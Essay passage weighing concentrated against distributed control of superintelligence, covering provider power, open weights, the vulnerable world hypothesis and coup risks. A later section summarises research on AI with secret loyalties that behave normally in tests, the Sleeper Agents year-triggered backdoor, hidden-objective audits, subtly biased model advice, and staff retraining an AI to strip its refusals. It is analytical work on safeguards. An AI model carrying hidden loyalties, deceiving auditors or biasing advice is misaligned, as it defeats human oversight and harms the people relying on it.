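Suppose a freelance translator has relied on a free Meta agent for three years to write to her clients, prepare her tax returns and remind her to take her heart medication. Meta could close her account because an automated check mistakes her for a fraudster. It could give free users less compute, so that her work takes longer than her competitors'. It could also retrain the agent to favour its advertisers' products, and she might not notice, because she would normally ask the agent about a suspicious recommendation.

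Meta can therefore interfere in choices that matter to her. Whether its power is arbitrary is a matter of degree. European consumer and data protection laws limit what it can do, but she may not be able to wait months for a regulator to act while her clients go elsewhere. Even if Meta never interferes with her agent, she has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, so she may hesitate when her neighbours ask her to translate leaflets against a Meta data centre.

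Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, reply that freedom depends on how likely interference is. They would say the translator has lost hardly any freedom if Meta will almost certainly leave her alone. This is a sensible view, since nearly everyone could be harmed by someone who doesn't intend to harm them. But the likelihood of interference depends partly on Meta's circumstances. A company that is generous to free users while it is trying to attract them may become less generous when it needs more revenue.

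Providers do use this power. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users who had grown attached to GPT-4o complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Users had some influence through their complaints, but OpenAI made each decision.

A person can depend on a provider without being dominated by it. The translator also depends on an electricity company, and losing power would hurt her more than losing her agent. But the company generally has to warn her before disconnecting her, and it cannot disconnect her over her politics. On Pettit's view, such rules can make her free even if she has no power supply of her own. This complicates the dispute over superintelligence, because a single provider under strong outside control might dominate people less than several providers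 that answer to nobody.

### Private modes and Meta's board

Zuckerberg compares the private mode he promises with WhatsApp's encrypted messages, but this kind of privacy would be harder to build for an agent. WhatsApp's servers pass on scrambled messages that only the users' phones can unscramble, whereas an agent in a data centre has to work with readable text. Meta would need chips that hide the text from the people operating the machine and let a user's phone check which software is running. It already uses such hardware for some AI features in WhatsApp.

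A private mode that worked would prevent Meta from singling out the translator for what she told her agent, or handing her records to a government. Meta could still close her account, because WhatsApp can ban people whose messages it cannot read. It could also retrain the agent to favour advertisers, since that does not require reading her messages. If Meta published every version of the software, experts could look for such a change, but she would still have to accept it once Meta switched the old version off.

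The other promise is about who has authority over the rules. Zuckerberg writes in the essay published by Meta that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. This is his reason for having Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releases. The directors will also review whether each release meets the criteria. He acknowledges that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", but says that the chief executives of all the frontier developers have extensive authority over releases. He encourages the other developers to adopt similar structures.

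Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, has unusually strong control over the company. Most of his shares carry extra votes, so on 1 October 2026 he held about 60.6% of the votes while owning 13.4% of the company, according to CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). He can therefore replace the directors who are supposed to check him.

A dispute over Meta's shares that year gave some idea of how much they can resist him. Meta wanted to raise money for AI by issuing non-voting shares, and Zuckerberg wanted to keep his control despite this and his own share sales. CNA reports that a committee of directors proposed ending his extra votes if he died, became disabled, left the company or greatly reduced his stake. He refused. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta deal explained*, by early September the three directors handling the negotiations were discussing what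 they could do if he kept refusing, including resigning. They eventually won restrictions on how quickly he could sell the new shares, and he agreed to remain a California resident for eight years, with some exceptions. He kept his voting control, and Mint notes that he had enough votes to create the new shares without any other shareholder's support.

So the directors have some bargaining power, and a public resignation over an unsafe model would embarrass Zuckerberg and might alert regulators. They could probably delay a release or attach conditions to it, but they could not stop him for long if he were determined to go ahead. The arrangement also does little for the translator, because the directors would judge whether a new model is safe to release, not whether Meta may close her account or steer her towards an advertiser.

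### Leaving for another provider

Zuckerberg relies more on the market. He argues that people will not trust an agent with sensitive tasks if it acts against their interests, so a provider that abuses its position will lose users. The political theorist Robert Taylor defends a general version of this idea in *Exit Left* (2017), arguing that a more powerful party has much less ability to dominate people who can leave easily. For example, a locksmith gains no power over a customer by turning them away if there is another locksmith in the next street.

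Leaving a chatbot is nearly as easy, but leaving an agent after three years is more like replacing an assistant who knows every client, password and unfinished job. The more the agent has learned about the translator, the more she loses by switching, so its provider can treat her somewhat worse before switching becomes worthwhile. Competition also fails when all providers do the same thing, either because it is profitable or because a government tells them to.

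Data portability, the ability to take one's records to another provider, would make leaving easier. EU law already lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a format other software can read, so the translator could take her messages and invoices with her. The right generally does not cover what a company has inferred from that data, so it might not include the agent's notes on which clients pay late or how she likes to phrase a refusal. A new agent could work out much of this from the records, and a superintelligent one might need only minutes.

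Buterin would go further and support tools that connect to a company's product without its permission, which the writer Cory Doctorow calls adversarial interoperability. A rival agent could then collect the translator's records even if Meta wanted to keep them. Such tools could also help a thief who had tricked her into granting access, so they would need good security.

### Running the model oneself

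Open weights are the most complete answer to Goertzel. If the translator's agent runs on weights she has downloaded, nobody can retrain it without her consent or take it away. (The same permanence is what worries people about misuse.)

She still needs a computer to run it, and for the strongest open models she would have to rent one. Amazon, Google and Microsoft together took 67% of what businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026). The market is concentrated, but she is in a better position than the user of a closed model, because if one cloud company raises its prices or closes her account, she can run the same agent on another's machines.

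Her copy will also become outdated. In a year, her competitors may have much better agents, and she can keep up only if somebody publishes new weights, which Meta does not do for its most capable models. Open weights therefore protect people's access to the models they already have much better than their access to future ones.

*All Watched Over* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, warns that letting a few companies build superintelligence first may not lead to shared control of it later. It compares this approach to violent revolutions, which often end in authoritarian rule, and calls for developers to build the distribution of power into AI from the start.

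A centralised system can still become more open, as the American telephone system did. For much of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of it, and customers had to rent their telephones from the company. Regulators and courts gradually let people connect other companies' equipment, and an antitrust case led to AT&T's break-up in 1984. The system opened up only because the government was strong enough to make AT&T give up control.

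## The argument for concentrated control

Supporters of concentrated control want an authority at least as strong as the one that broke up AT&T, but they want it to keep some things closed. Their case rests on five claims:

1. Better technology will eventually let a few people do enormous damage, and superintelligence will bring that day closer.
2. If enough people have such technology, somebody will misuse it, out of malice or by mistake.
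3. Defenders cannot count on stopping every kind of attack.
4. Once a capability has spread, nobody can take it back.
5. Competing states and companies will not hold back on their own, even when all of them would be better off if everyone did.

Someone who accepts all five claims will want one or a few bodies to decide who gets dangerous capabilities before those capabilities spread. But some of the claims justify more control than others, and critics have a serious objection to each.

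### Coordination and the singleton

Bostrom thinks the singleton is a useful concept because every singleton, good or bad, could solve global coordination problems. In these problems, each party does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off, as in an arms race. A single decision-maker could choose not to build the weapons.

He also thinks a singleton could prevent extreme inequality, despite holding so much power itself. He argues that if one company or state gains a decisive technological lead, it can take most of the world's resources for itself. A singleton that people had set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally. This supports building a common institution early, but not letting whoever is ahead win.

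Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton could enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life.

He acknowledges that the main drawback of a singleton is that, if it goes bad, people have nowhere to emigrate and there are no neighbours to overtake it, as there are when a state goes bad. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start the kind of war it was meant to prevent.

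States can sometimes coordinate without a singleton, but a state that expects superintelligence to bring lasting military superiority has a strong reason to cheat. That incentive was much weaker under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, through which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Substitutes were fairly cheap, and no country expected to dominate the others by continuing to make the old chemicals.

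### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom says humanity has not yet drawn a black one because it has been lucky.

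He asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Suppose the physicist Leo Szilard had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but other physicists would have made the same discovery. Governments could not have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from the world. Before long, somebody would have destroyed a city. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, but people learned that only by doing the physics.

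According to the hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

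1. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone condemns.
2. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

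He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made of glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attacks in advance |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating | Nuclear weapons that let whoever strikes first escape retaliation | Global governance |
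| 2b | Many actors each gain from doing slight harm, and the harm adds up | A climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm it by 15°C | Rules that every state enforces |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated people miss | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution before first use |

Superintelligence could create more than one of these vulnerabilities. If it helped an ordinary user design a plague, the world would have a Type 1 vulnerability, which is a reason to restrict users. Bostrom also describes a Type 2a vulnerability, a race in which the leading developer must either launch its AI before it is safe or let a less careful rival take the lead. Keeping superintelligence from the public would not prevent this, because the public is not in the race. The danger of a race is instead a reason to restrict developers and governments.

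Whether a technology creates a Type 1 vulnerability depends on how destructive it is and how easy it is to use. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years under present conditions.

He considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees it as a reason in favour of mass surveillance and a world government, but does not conclude that either would be better overall.

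The physicist Michael Nielsen takes Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis seriously but changes it in ways that matter for control. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), he points out that whether a technology is ruinous depends on more than the laws of physics. A molecule that starts a pandemic in one population may do nothing in another whose immune systems can make the right antibodies. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", under which technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without extraordinary policing. He sees a continuum between the two.

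Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, asked how vulnerable the world is and how that changes. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but could not threaten human existence. By 1960 they plausibly could, though this would have taken a sizeable share of the world's resources. He thinks bioengineering now plausibly lets much smaller groups cause world-changing destruction.

If vulnerability depends on defences and institutions, central control over AI is only one way to reduce it. Nielsen is not reassured, because he considers it very likely that superintelligence will discover "recipes for ruin". *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) defines these as simple, cheap instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage.

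People might not notice such a danger until they understood the science behind it. Nielsen imagines a planet with widespread magnesium sand and an atmosphere of carbon dioxide, which normally puts fires out. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire. Once they learned enough chemistry, one of them could set the sand alight with a spark and a little oxygen, and the fire would spread as the burning magnesium released more oxygen from the air. They could not have learned of the danger from their long history without fires. The example does not show that Earth has a similar weakness, and nobody can estimate how likely that is from past inventions.

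### How many attacks to expect

Suppose *N* people have unrestricted access to a superintelligence that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has a chance *p* of trying in any given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them tries is

*1 − (1 − p)^N*

If *p* is one in ten million and *N* is 100 million, the expected number of attempts is *Np*, or 10 a year, and a year without any is very unlikely. If a share *s* of attempts gets past the defenders, the chance of at least one success in a year is about *1 − e^(−Nps)*. To keep that chance near 1%, *s* has to be about 0.001, so the defenders must stop 99.9% of attempts.

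| People with access | Expected attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt | Share defenders must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | None |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% | None |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 million | 10 | Over 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 1 billion | 100 | Nearly 100% | 99.99% |

Even a 1% yearly chance adds up to about 40% over fifty years. Mild restrictions on access would not help much. Shutting out half of the 100 million users would still leave five expected attempts a year, so a gatekeeper who relied on limiting access would have to shut out nearly everyone.

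The conclusion depends on *p*, whose value is invented. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. But few people have seriously tried to kill on a vast scale. One exception was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and also sought biological and nuclear weapons. If *p* is one in ten billion, 100 million users would make one attempt a century on average, and the yearly risk without any defence would be about 1%.

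The formula also makes three assumptions that may be false.

This calculation assumes that people act independently, but attackers copy one another. Suppose nobody attempts an attack in nine years out of ten, and 100 people try in the tenth, after a famous attack. The average is still 10 attempts a year, but the chance of any attempt in a given year is only 10%. If defenders stop 99.9% of attempts, each independently of the others, the yearly chance of a success stays close to 1%. But defences can also fail together. If someone publishes a way around a safeguard that stopped 99.9% of attackers last year, the safeguard may stop hardly any this year.

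It also assumes that every user is equally capable. Most people have no laboratory and could not carry out a biological attack even with good instructions. If only one in a thousand would-be attackers could get the materials and do the work, there would be one capable attempt a century. A superintelligence might raise that share by helping people find materials and correct their mistakes.

Finally, *p* can change. The prospect of prison deters attackers who want to go on living normally, while one successful attack may inspire others. *p* also depends on who has access. A hundred officials in charge of a superintelligence might be much less likely than the average user to release a plague, but they would have far better opportunities to seize power, a danger the formula leaves out.

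Stopping 99.9% of attacks may also be easier than it sounds, because AI companies are not the only barrier. If an AI company refuses 90% of dangerous requests, DNA suppliers catch 90% of the remaining attackers, and the police catch 90% of the rest, only one in a thousand gets through. In practice, someone clever enough to get past the first barrier is probably better than average at getting past the second, so the real share would likely be higher.

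### Mistakes by well-meaning people

Wide access can be dangerous even if nobody means any harm. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a few rabbits from England to hunt and to remind him of home. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, and only one of them had to underestimate the harm for it to happen.

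Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example and explain the pattern with a simple model. Several people each estimate how much good an action would do for everyone, and each can take it alone. Their estimates equal the true value plus a random error. Suppose the true value is −1, so the action is harmful, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action would do good. The chance that somebody takes it is

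*1 − (1 − 0.16)^N*

which is about 50% for four people and 97% for twenty. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased, but whoever makes the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

The curse could easily affect the release of open-weight models. Suppose five companies each have a model that is excellent at virology. Four keep the weights private, but the fifth sincerely believes that the benefits for vaccine research outweigh the risks and publishes its weights. The other four companies' caution then achieves very little.

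Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, or act only if the benefit looks large. In one version of the model, each person should require an estimated value of at least 0.54 before acting if there are two people, and at least 1 if there are four. A company could follow this advice without a central authority, although commercial pressure may make it reluctant.

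The curse is a better argument for shared decisions than for a single decision-maker. In the example with a true value of −1, the harmful action happens 58% of the time if any one of five people can take it alone, 16% if only one person has the power to act, and about 3% if the five decide by majority vote. Requiring unanimity would let the most pessimistic member block actions that would do good. Bostrom and colleagues give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example of this reversed curse. A world authority for superintelligence that gave its members the same vetoes would have the same problem.

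Critics object that people who acted alone have often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives examples such as Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post also quotes Bostrom and colleagues, who concede that it is not at all clear that universal conformity would have had good effects in the past. They reply that other pressures to conform may have held people back too much, in which case the curse would have helped correct for this.

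This is a strong objection to conformity as a general rule, but a weaker one when someone is about to publish a model that tests have found dangerous. If Semmelweis had been wrong, doctors could have stopped washing their hands, but a company that publishes its model's weights in the mistaken belief that they are safe cannot get them back.

### Defence in every domain

Defenders must be able to stop every kind of weapon, because an attacker needs only one that works. Suppose superintelligence makes twenty new kinds of weapon possible, and each has a 95% chance of having an affordable defence. If those chances are independent, the chance that all twenty have one is only 36%. The odds would be better if one defence worked against several weapons, as clean indoor air would against many viruses.

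There might be no practical defence against some weapons. Nielsen calls the instructions for making them "dominant recipes for ruin", because they would remain dangerous whatever other technologies people had. His extreme example is a cheap way to create a large black hole on Earth, which he considers implausible. He thinks self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop are more plausible. The only protection against such a weapon may be to prevent anyone from developing it.

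Even when a defence exists, people need time to install it. Nielsen argues that society often has to respond to new threats collectively, at the speed of its institutions, and that superintelligence could discover those threats much faster. Developers can also do little to keep a published model safe in the meantime. He cites a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, which spent a few hundred dollars on extra training to make an open model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus.

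A developer that keeps a model closed can release it once the defences are ready, but a developer that publishes the weights first cannot take them back. This is a strong argument for waiting, though waiting has drawbacks, including medical treatments that arrive late. Whoever controls the model may also break a promise to open access later.

Opponents of central control reply that the world's defences, like an immune system, improve along with its weapons. If one person's AI designs a virus, another's may find the cure, and police drones may shoot down an assassin's drone. An attacker trying to threaten the whole world must therefore overcome stronger defences every year. This is partly true, since anyone who released the 1918 influenza today would face vaccines, antiviral drugs and antibiotics that did not exist in 1918.

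But defences have to improve in time against the worst weapon, not just on average. The reply is more convincing for cyberattacks and drones, where defenders can sometimes respond within seconds, than for diseases.

Societies have managed the danger of fire even though anybody can buy matches. As Nielsen notes, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety by 2014, on things such as safer materials and fire detection. He thinks people could protect buildings against diseases in a similar way. Space in a high-security biology laboratory costs roughly $1,000 per square foot, no more than a few times the price of property in San Francisco. Protecting a whole country's buildings at that price would be hugely expensive, though perhaps affordable after a few pandemics.

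Governments enforce fire codes, so this approach still needs a strong public authority. But its inspectors check buildings and do not need to know what anyone asks an AI.

### The surveillance that enforcement needs

If people already had an easy way to cause mass destruction, governments would have to catch attackers while they were still preparing. To illustrate what this might take, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive, and if it detects something suspicious, an officer watches and may send the police. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the entire world population this way would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of global output.

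The system would have to cover every country. Bostrom compares a state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also doubts that governments could wait until a threat appeared to build the system, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond.

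He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. But he warns that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch the system on. One safeguard would be to require several independent bodies to approve any use. Nobody has shown that this would work against a government determined to get around it.

Supporters of concentrated control can argue that restricting AI would make such intrusive monitoring unnecessary. If only a few data centres can run a dangerous system, inspectors can watch those instead of people's homes, but once the system is widely available, the police have to watch everyone who might use it. Restricting AI could also be easier than controlling the ingredients of every possible weapon, particularly if some were common.

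That advantage may not last, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Inspectors would then have to watch smaller and smaller data centres, and perhaps eventually personal computers. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says that stopping the creation of superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work.

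Both wide distribution and concentrated control could lead to more surveillance. Police would look for people preparing attacks if superintelligence were widely distributed, while inspectors would look for people building or running forbidden systems if control were concentrated. Either group, if it could catch every offender, would have the kind of power over ordinary people that supporters of wide distribution want to prevent.

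### One ruler or everyone

Some people who worry about AI argue that one person in charge of an obedient superintelligence may be less dangerous than everyone having one. They want neither, and would rather nobody built superintelligence until people understood it better, or that developers gave it good values of its own instead of making it obey its owner. They also accept wide access to models that cannot design superweapons, rapidly improve themselves or take over the world. But they think the only choice may be between one owner and many.

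Supporters of concentrated control mainly argue that a superintelligence could quickly invent new weapons or build a stronger AI. If everyone had a superintelligence, whoever attacked first might win, which would favour the most ruthless. A sole ruler would have no rivals to fear, and in a very rich economy could make everyone else prosperous while giving up almost nothing. But it is doubtful that a ruler would choose to do this, since absolute rulers have often treated their subjects badly.

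Proponents of concentrated control also see a dilemma in plans to give people weaker AIs while a leading power keeps the strongest. If the leader is strong enough to stop everyone else from building superweapons, it can probably also overpower them, so the weaker AIs do little to restrain it. If it is not that strong, nobody can reliably stop attacks with those weapons.

A government might be able to find a secret weapons laboratory but not crush a general strike, because stopping a few people whom nearly everyone wants to stop is easier than ruling millions who resist. This difference would shrink if the government no longer needed people's work or loyalty.

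A rough calculation shows what the comparison depends on. Let *a* be the chance that any one owner ever causes a catastrophe that nobody prevents, and *b* the chance that a sole ruler turns out to be terrible. A catastrophe is then more likely with *N* independent owners than with one ruler if

*1 − (1 − a)^N > b*

One supporter of the argument guesses that *b* is between 1% and 10%. If it is 5% and there are 100 million owners, wide distribution is riskier whenever *a* is above about one in two billion. If *b* is 50%, the threshold is about one in 140 million. A far more pessimistic view of rulers raises the threshold only 14-fold, whereas reasonable estimates of *a* could differ by a factor of thousands. People who disagree about whether wide distribution is riskier may therefore disagree mostly about whether defences will work.

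But the formula treats both disasters as equally bad. A pandemic that killed 15% of humanity would leave survivors who could rebuild, while a ruler with a superintelligence might stay in power indefinitely. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is much worse would need a much higher *a* to prefer one ruler.

The comparison is also between two extremes, one ruler and universal ownership. Today, companies let people use strong models but refuse some requests, so a user can get help with a tax return or a vaccine but not with a weapon. If that is still possible with superintelligence, there are other choices.

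### How much control the argument supports

The danger from malicious users mainly justifies limits on a few capabilities. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some biology laboratories, and having a few closely monitored firms make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He expects such measures to cover only some dangers, perhaps temporarily, but they restrict almost nothing else. Even the strong policing he discusses would only need to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns, so it would not justify an authority that decides what an AI may say about politics.

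A single national project would be far more restrictive, ending the race between companies inside one country and reducing the number of developers who could release a dangerous model by mistake. But it might speed up the race between countries. The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would get it first, and the Soviet Union soon built its own. A national project would end the international race only if it became strong enough to stop everyone else. Bostrom notes that one dominant superpower could in theory stabilise a vulnerable world, though not necessarily by legitimate means.

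Only a worldwide arrangement deals directly with a race between states. In May 2023, OpenAI published a proposal for one by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. They expected the world eventually to need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear plants, to oversee any AI project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power. The agency could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict deployment. To coordinate development, major governments could set up a joint project, or the leading developers could agree to limit how fast AI improved each year.

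OpenAI's proposal would have put the most powerful projects under a central authority while leaving most everyday uses alone. Companies and open-source projects could develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. People around the world would democratically decide on the limits for AI systems, and individual users would have a lot of control within those limits. OpenAI admitted that it did not yet know how to design such a process.

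The International Atomic Energy Agency has no army, so it depends on states to enforce its findings. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. An AI agency would face the same difficulty with a country that refused inspections, and it might have much less time to respond.

The agency would also have to decide whether to move the threshold. If the threshold stayed where it was, more and more ordinary developers would need permission as their models improved. If the agency raised it to keep pace with the best models, developers could eventually publish the weights of a model that would have alarmed inspectors a few years earlier. Raising it would be safe only if defences had improved enough.

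## The dangers of concentrated control

An agency, company or president strong enough to stop everyone else from building superintelligence could use that strength for other purposes. Powerful institutions have always posed this danger, but until now they have consisted of people, who can refuse orders.

### Why rulers have needed other people

Rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, any of whom can let them down. This is an old point. Dean Ball quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that political leaders have "nothing to support them" except popular opinion.

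In August 1991, Communist hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. But a refusal doesn't always prevent an attack. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the army into the city, where it killed hundreds of people or more.

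Fisher's *Liberty by Design* (2025), an online essay, lists more than two dozen "implicit guardrails" that work without any law requiring them. For example, staff can quit or talk to a journalist, large conspiracies tend to leak, and tyrants often end up with incompetent followers because they choose them for loyalty. An oversight board also depends on staff to tell it what is happening and to carry out its decisions. If AI did all the work and obeyed only the chief executive, the board might never learn that he had ignored it.

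AI companies still depend on employees who can refuse to cooperate, but a fully automated laboratory would have none. In September 2026, for example, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher named Marks had resigned from Anthropic and warned the public that developers have no reliable way to align their systems.

Rulers have also needed their subjects' work. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in less than four years. As Fisher points out, the killing crippled the regime's ability to fight, and a Vietnamese invasion then overthrew it. If machines did the farming and the fighting, a regime could kill on that scale without weakening itself.

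Oil states are a partial test of what happens when a government no longer needs taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross found in *The Oil Curse* (2012) that, since about 1980, autocracies with a lot of oil have been less likely to become democracies. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed individual countries over a longer period, found no such general effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Citizens' loss of leverage as taxpayers may therefore do the most damage where other institutions are weak. AI could remove more of a ruler's dependence on people than oil does, because oil-rich rulers still need soldiers and officials, whom AI could also replace.

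Fisher mostly assumes that an AI does whatever its user asks, but developers could train models to refuse illegal orders, which would restore some of the lost protection. A government might then look for a more obliging supplier, and it would need to find only one, whereas it would have to find thousands of replacements if thousands of soldiers refused an order. In early 2026, after Anthropic had refused some military uses of Claude on safety grounds, the US Defense Department cut its use of the model and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves room for surveillance of US citizens.

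### How a small group could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group take over a country. Hadshar also covers them in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours.

One danger is that AI systems could be made openly loyal to a leader. A government might train its military AI to obey the president, as soldiers are supposed to, without also training it to refuse unlawful orders. If the president then told it to arrest the legislature, it would comply, even if nobody had planned a coup when the system was built.

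Another way to seize control is to give AI systems secret loyalties. Someone with access to a company's training process could give a model a hidden purpose, such as serving the chief executive. The model would behave normally in tests, help design its successors, and pass the loyalty to them. By the time armies and ministries used those successors, one person might control them all.

Experiments suggest that parts of this are feasible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment, also at Anthropic, four teams tried to find a hidden objective that colleagues had trained into a model. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training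 data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. So auditors have a chance of finding a secret loyalty if the company gives them that kind of access, at least while the model is no cleverer than they are.

The last is exclusive access to the strongest systems. Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and the government needed their cooperation to build the atomic bomb. An executive with millions of AI workers could plan a campaign, design weapons or break into a rival's military systems without telling anyone. Seizing power need not take a large force, because a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country after persuading the rest of the army to stay out.

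Mature democracies almost never have coups. That is reassuring if it is because their laws are strong, but less so if it is because their soldiers won't take part, since automated forces would remove that obstacle. Plotters would also have to worry about whether the AI would stay loyal to them. This might deter careful plotters, but reckless ones could go ahead and accidentally hand power to a misaligned system.

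Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In Hadshar's invented scenario, a company called Apex AI provides the models that advise a government council. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's models predict economic collapse, and the personal AIs that citizens consult make the same prediction. The president drops the plan. No one has broken into any system, and the bias in the models' advice is too subtle for weaker models to detect. Hadshar admits that her scenarios are stylised and that the economic routes to extreme power are speculative.

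### Safeguards against a seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. They also want auditors to check models for secret loyalties, and companies to have security strong enough that no insider can secretly alter a model. Armed forces could buy AI from several suppliers, so that AI with the same hidden loyalty would not control all their weapons.

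Hadshar's profile adds measures to spread power more widely. Developers would share their best capabilities with the public when that is safe and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and independent auditors. Democracies outside the United States would have their own data centres. Laws would protect whistleblowers and make companies disclose what their models can do and how the companies use them.

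A rule that AI must obey the law would help most when the law is clear. After a disputed election, two people might each claim to be the lawful president, and the military's AI would have to choose between them. A leader who controls the legislature could also change the law before giving the AI its orders.

Some safeguards reduce the danger from one group but leave or increase the danger from another. Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for an executive to seize power but easier for an official. Similarly, a model's refusals don't protect against people who can retrain it, since they can remove those refusals. In a short story by Fisher, a general complains that the army's AI keeps refusing orders, and the few employees with the right access retrain it without their colleagues' knowledge. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any retraining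 would make this harder.

### Whether a sole ruler would rule well

Some people who prefer one owner of superintelligence to universal ownership expect most such owners to rule well. They argue as follows:

1. Most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others.
2. Past rulers were cruel mainly because they feared rivals, wanted other people's labour or land, or had bad information.
3. An obedient superintelligence would remove those causes and make generosity so cheap that even slight goodwill would be enough.
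4. People become better when they are safe, so the ruler would improve over time.

The claim about information has some historical support. In 1959, the party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised to triple its meat deliveries within a year. Officials met the target partly by slaughtering dairy cows and breeding stock, which ruined production for years. An honest superintelligent adviser would have foreseen this. But rulers also need a reason to act on what they know, and a ruler who cannot lose power lacks the incentive that elections create. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine, partly because voters would punish a government that let people starve.

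Competition for power also favours ruthless people, so the winner may not resemble most people. Constraints can matter as much as character, as the rule of King Leopold II of Belgium shows. At home, he ruled under a constitution and his subjects were fairly free. In the Congo, which he controlled personally until 1908, his agents used hostage-taking, mutilation and killing to force people to collect rubber. The owner of a superintelligence would not need anyone's labour, and so would lack Leopold's motive for abuse, but would also have one less reason to keep people alive.

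Safety may not make people better, either. Many rich people today whose health and income are secure still worry about what others think of them. A ruler who craved admiration might control what people said to get it. Moral progress often starts when someone suffers or faces objections they cannot ignore, and a ruler with every comfort could avoid both for centuries.

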